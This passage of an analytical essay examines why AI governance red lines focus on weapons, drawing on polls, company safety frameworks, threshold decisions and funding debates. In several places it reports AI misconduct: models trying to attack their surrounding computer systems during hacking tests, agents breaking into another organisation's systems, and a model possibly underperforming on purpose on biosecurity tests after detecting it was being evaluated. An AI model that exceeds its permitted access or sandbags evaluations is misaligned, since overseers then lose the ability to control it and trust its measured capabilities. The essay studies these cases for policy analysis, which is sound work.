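- The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March whether AI would decrease or increase the number of job opportunities, or make little difference. Seventy per cent chose a decrease, compared with 56% a year earlier.

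These questions were about jobs alone, so they can't show whether people fear weapons more or less. Surveys that compare several worries are more useful. In September 2025, Verasight's *What worries people about AI* found that 86% of 1,519 people were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 82% about job losses and 81% about bias. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a study of 16 concerns in which misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked clearly highest.

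Election manipulation ranked first among the eight concerns in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025). Almost 40% of respondents were "extremely concerned" that someone could use realistic fake photos and audio to manipulate an election. Their second-greatest concern was AI-generated calls or messages that trick people into giving up personal information. Worldwide, cybersecurity is usually the top concern, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review that bases this on a 2023 survey.

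Rankings like these depend on which fears the pollsters list, and few people are likely to bring up bioweapons unprompted when the questions are about daily life.

For its poll *AI Usage* (2026), YouGov asked 1,082 American adults about a list of things AI might do, including "Provide instructions for making weapons". About 76% objected to that, the same share that objected to AI generating "undressed" images of real adults. For identifying private individuals in pictures without their consent, the share was 77%, and for recommending how people should vote, it was 73%. The weapons item covered all kinds of weapons, so some respondents may have been thinking of guns. A large majority would accept a red line on weapons, but about as many would accept one on several other uses of AI.

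Pollsters can also suggest a harm to the people they survey. In June 2026, AIPI (2026) asked Americans about government testing of advanced models and explained that the tests would cover risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Because the explanation mentioned bioweapons, support for testing wouldn't show whether people had been worried about them beforehand.

These results suggest, but don't quite prove, that voters rank jobs, fraud and misinformation above weapons. If so, voters' ability to picture a bioweapon was not why politicians adopted the red line. This is consistent with Tversky and Kahneman, because the examples that come to mind are the scam calls people have received and the colleagues they have heard of losing work, while nobody has met a victim of an AI-assisted epidemic.

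The polls are much weaker evidence about officials, who have different examples to draw on. Some had managed a pandemic, some had received Anthropic's briefing, and many worked in departments that plan for biological attacks. No published survey seems to have measured which AI dangers officials find easiest to imagine, so the explanation is plausible for them but largely untested.

Experts do rank weapons highly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round study of 272 specialists from 37 countries. The most common top concern, at 26.8%, was a category that combined weapons and cyberattacks, so the figure doesn't show how many specialists were thinking of pathogens rather than hacking.

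People who know the practical obstacles don't seem to be calmer than everyone else, though we would expect them to be if vividness alone had put weapons on the list. In the forecasting surveys, biology experts were about as worried as superforecasters, and virologists overestimated AI's help to novices by more than superforecasters did. Expertise may not protect people from a compelling story, and may simply let them imagine it in more detail.

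## Whether the line is popular because it can be tested and met with safeguards

Companies write their own safety frameworks, so they have reason to choose dangers they can test for and guard against. Help with weapons is one such danger, though the safeguards seem to matter more than the tests. When models approached the thresholds for biological weapons in 2025, companies could not tell whether the models had crossed them, so they added safeguards and released the models. No company seems to have stopped training a model because it might help someone make a weapon.

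### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, has two weapons thresholds. The first covers existing kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The second covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

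For existing weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. For new weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

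OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. OpenAI rates a model High if, compared with the tools of 2021, it enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. It rates a model Critical if the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process for a biological threat without human help.

In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind sets its threshold at help for people with low or medium resources that would add to the expected harm on a severe scale.

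| Threshold | Main duty | Does anything have to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing weapons | Maintain ASL-3 protections | No |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Extend those protections; advise policymakers | No |
| OpenAI, High | Safeguards against misuse and theft | Release waits for the safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical | Specify stronger safeguards | Development halts until OpenAI has specified them |
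| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Show that the model is safe enough to release | Release waits for internal approval |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company dropped that commitment in a February 2026 rewrite, arguing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. METR's count of frameworks with halting conditions predates this change.

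Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some situations, for example when it has a clear lead over its competitors. But the promise applies only to models that meet the company's threshold for automating AI research, so it would not cover a model that helped people make weapons but fell short of that threshold. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. By contrast, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, points out that Anthropic will maintain the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

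If a new model from Larkfield, the invented company, gave novices a lot of help with weapons, the company's own rule would stop both the model's release and the next training run. Under Anthropic's policy or OpenAI's High threshold, Larkfield would need safeguards for the new model but could start training the next one.

### Why weapons are easier to test for

One of OpenAI's five conditions for tracking a danger is that it can measure abilities closely related to the harm. OpenAI published these conditions in April 2025, more than a year after its first framework covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they can't be why it first chose those weapons. But they did affect which dangers it kept on the list. Biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks stayed, persuasion came off, and nuclear and radiological weapons moved to a list of subjects for further research.

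The research list also includes self-replication, deceiving overseers and deliberately doing badly on tests. OpenAI says some of these dangers need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others do no direct harm but could weaken its safeguards. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it mentions the difficulty of handling classified information. This supports the idea that companies leave nuclear weapons out partly because governments keep the relevant knowledge secret.

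Tests of weapons capability use harmless stand-in tasks to measure what a model can do, or what a person can do with its help. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of OpenAI's latest tests. In one, the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, and its predictions were checked against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it carried out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms.

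Deception and power seeking depend on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A model might deceive people only when it expects not to be caught, so testers have to make it believe the opportunity is real. In tests reported in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company gave models very hard hacking exercises and watched whether they would attack the surrounding computer systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and the newer Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised that it was being tested.

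Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It has since revised the definition twice. But it also revised its threshold for new weapons in May, so the difference between the two thresholds is one of degree.

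Self-replication fits the testing explanation less well. Anthropic's first framework had a threshold for it, but in October 2024 the company downgraded this to a checkpoint that only prompts further tests and preparations. Anthropic said the abilities it had described no longer seemed dangerous enough to require ASL-3 protections, and did not say that the danger was hard to test for.

### Where the tests fall short

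The thresholds themselves are imprecise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, points out that a model might reach OpenAI's High threshold whether it enables 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them. Karnofsky's illustration at least included a figure for the chance of success.

Companies also disagree about who counts as a novice. For Amazon's biology tests, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have passed at least one relevant college course and excluded anyone with a degree in the subject. Anthropic's example of a novice is someone with an undergraduate science degree, so a biology graduate would fit Anthropic's threshold but could not have taken part in Amazon's tests. Gupta and colleagues also cite a review in which no company's report on a model met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

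OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons too. Ease of testing is therefore unlikely to be why its framework includes chemical weapons.

A more recent worry is that models may not show testers everything they can do. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested, and it scored slightly worse on tests for the High biological threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that the model may have underperformed on purpose. If models do that, weapons tests share much of the problem with tests for deception, because a test measures a model's ability only if the model performs as well as it can.

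### What companies did near the thresholds

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its weapons threshold, although it had not established that it had.

OpenAI was in the same position two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. It did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model and, in 2026, for all three GPT-5.6 models. In November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller version, Sol, as High. OpenAI released all these models with safeguards.

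Google did something similar in August 2025, when its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached an early-warning level for CBRN help. The company added protections and released the model.

These decisions are hard to explain if companies chose the weapons line because tests give clear results. The companies acted without clear results, and they could do so because they had safeguards available. If their only option had been to withhold the model, they would probably have demanded much stronger evidence before acting.

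Only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt to development, and GPT-6.2 Astra did not reach it for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for that level. Mowshowitz doubts the model deserved a Critical rating but isn't sure.

Outside testers at SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, found a problem with the same model's safeguards before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused one set of harmful requests when tested with one layer of protection switched off. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

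The closest thing to a halt over weapons was probably OpenAI's decision in July 2025 to postpone a model that anyone would be able to download. The company said it needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. It trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, concluded that even this version fell short of the High level, and released the original in August.

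### The pauses of August 2026

OpenAI did stop some training in the summer of 2026, but over cyberattacks and control of its own models. Its agents had broken into another organisation's systems during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts many AI models. In response, it paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

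On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra. It paused any work on the model that did not yet meet its new security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold.

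That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's protections as significantly stronger.

OpenAI says the pauses caused "great cost and delays", but smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, and the public had the model within four weeks of the first warning. The framework's wording made this easier, because a Critical rating halts development only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides when it has done so.

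This shows that a company can halt part of its work when a model nears a capability threshold, especially after a real incident. Weapons assistance has never caused a similar halt.

### Habryka and Segerie on vague wording

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there in 2025 that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* did not contain real red lines. To him, a red line is a clear threshold that triggers drastic action when crossed. He thought the campaign's examples were just bad things AI might do, and that developers had arguably already crossed the weapons line.

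To make the point, he invented three more lines in the same style: bans on AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population, AI that spreads inaccurate information, and AI that takes water from communities with shortages. He thought all three were terrible policies but could not see how their form differed from that of the campaign's examples. He also worried that signatories thought they were agreeing to very different things.

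Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, one of the campaign's lead organisers, replied that the Call was only a first step. Governments would have to negotiate the lines, and a technical body could then define them precisely and update the definitions as the science changed. He accepted that lines on AI behaviour have a grey area. But he thought having a limit mattered more than its exact value, and said regulators in aviation and nuclear power also choose somewhat arbitrary limits, such as a one in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe.

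Habryka was right about the campaign's wording. Its weapons example sets no minimum amount of help, and by then Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model that might have been able to meaningfully help a novice. His claim is weaker when applied to the Beijing scientists' version, which requires a substantial increase in ability, because the trials since then have had mixed results.

Segerie's reply is reasonable for a treaty, since diplomats often leave technical limits to specialists. But it doesn't answer the worry about signatories, who could not know what the specialists would decide.

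Segerie quoted OpenAI's Critical thresholds for self-improvement and cyberattacks, but not the one for biology, as examples of lines that were already precise. Less than a year later, Astra reached the cyber threshold. OpenAI could announce this publicly because the wording was fairly specific, but it then released the model with safeguards instead of taking the drastic action Habryka had in mind.

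The exchange also counts against the idea that the campaign included weapons because that line can be tested. Its organisers could have borrowed a more precise threshold from a company framework, but they chose broad wording, probably because more people could accept it.

### Whether the line suits the companies

A company loses little by blocking help with weapons. Most customers never ask about dangerous pathogens, so the safeguards mainly inconvenience biologists. Anthropic can exempt users it trusts.

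Limits on hacking are more burdensome, because finding security flaws is part of ordinary software work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its restrictions to block some legitimate defensive work. The company's new monitoring system also uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A strict limit on automated AI research would be even more burdensome, since companies use AI to build their next models.

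Anthropic's promises fit this pattern. On existing weapons, it expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry, but it offers no such assurance about AI that could automate research. However, it is about as confident that it can prevent sabotage by its models, so weapons are not the only danger it thinks it can handle.

The timing fits this explanation less well, because Anthropic promised in 2023 to hold back dangerous models before it had built the classifiers it now relies on. It accepted a line that might have stopped its work, though it later weakened the promise. The scientists in Beijing and the ministers in Seoul had no models to sell. Convenience therefore better explains why companies kept the weapons line than why anyone first proposed it.

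### Funders in Washington

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics said this network was drawing lawmakers' attention away from harms AI was already causing and toward speculative disasters. In December, Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and had helped draft Biden's executive order.

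Karnofsky, whose papers use weapons as their main example, co-founded Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. Open Philanthropy has also funded biosecurity work at NTI and Johns Hopkins University, so some of the people who seem to have reached the same view independently had the same funder.

But funding doesn't show that anyone's view was insincere or wrong. The foundation funded pandemic work years before chatbots became a concern, and it may simply have funded people who already agreed with it. RAND's early study found no significant uplift, a result that a funder trying to spread alarm would not have wanted.

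The claim also doesn't easily explain why weapons became more prominent than other dangers. Open Philanthropy also funded research on loss of control, which American officials gave less attention. The money may have helped put catastrophic risks on the agenda in Washington, and officials may then have picked the one that seemed most familiar. Trump's officials kept weapons on their list after rejecting much of Biden's AI policy, so the topic no longer depended on the people who had promoted it under Biden.

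### Open and closed models

The weapons line could also favour companies that keep their models closed, so that customers can use them only through the company's own service. These companies can screen conversations with classifiers and ban users. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without the classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry include precautions against theft of model weights. A company can't protect weights from theft while giving them away. If governments made these recommendations binding, no developer could openly publish a model that had crossed the weapons threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI could still sell access to theirs, so both would benefit commercially.

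This advantage comes from a real difference between the two kinds of model, so it is weak evidence about motive. Meta was the best-known American developer of open models when it published its framework in February 2025, and it included biological and chemical weapons anyway. OpenAI released an open model in August 2025, which shows that developers can still publish models that fall below the threshold.

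The same advantage exists for any misuse that a company can detect by monitoring its users, including cyberattacks and fraud. It might help explain why companies prefer red lines on misuse, but it can't explain why they choose biological and chemical weapons in particular.

### How to tell influence from agreement

Dated early drafts of Biden's order or the Seoul statement would help most. If they became public, researchers could see who suggested the weapons passage and whether government specialists had already proposed something similar.

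Researchers could also compare congressional offices that hosted funded fellows with similar offices that did not, before and after the fellows arrived. If both groups of offices became equally interested in AI and biological weapons, the fellows probably made little difference. Researchers could also ask biosecurity specialists about their funding and their estimates of the risk. Similar risk estimates from specialists with and without ties to the foundation or the companies would suggest real agreement, though funders may choose people for their views.

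Support from outside the network is useful only if it is independent. China's governance framework is weaker evidence than it looks, because its wording closely follows Biden's order. The OPCW working group's report came late, but it is probably better evidence because its members started from their own work on chemical weapons.

The best evidence that companies hold this line for more than commercial reasons would be a decision that cost them a lot of money. For example, OpenAI might rate a model Critical for biology, lack adequate safeguards, and stop developing it while a competitor sold something similar.
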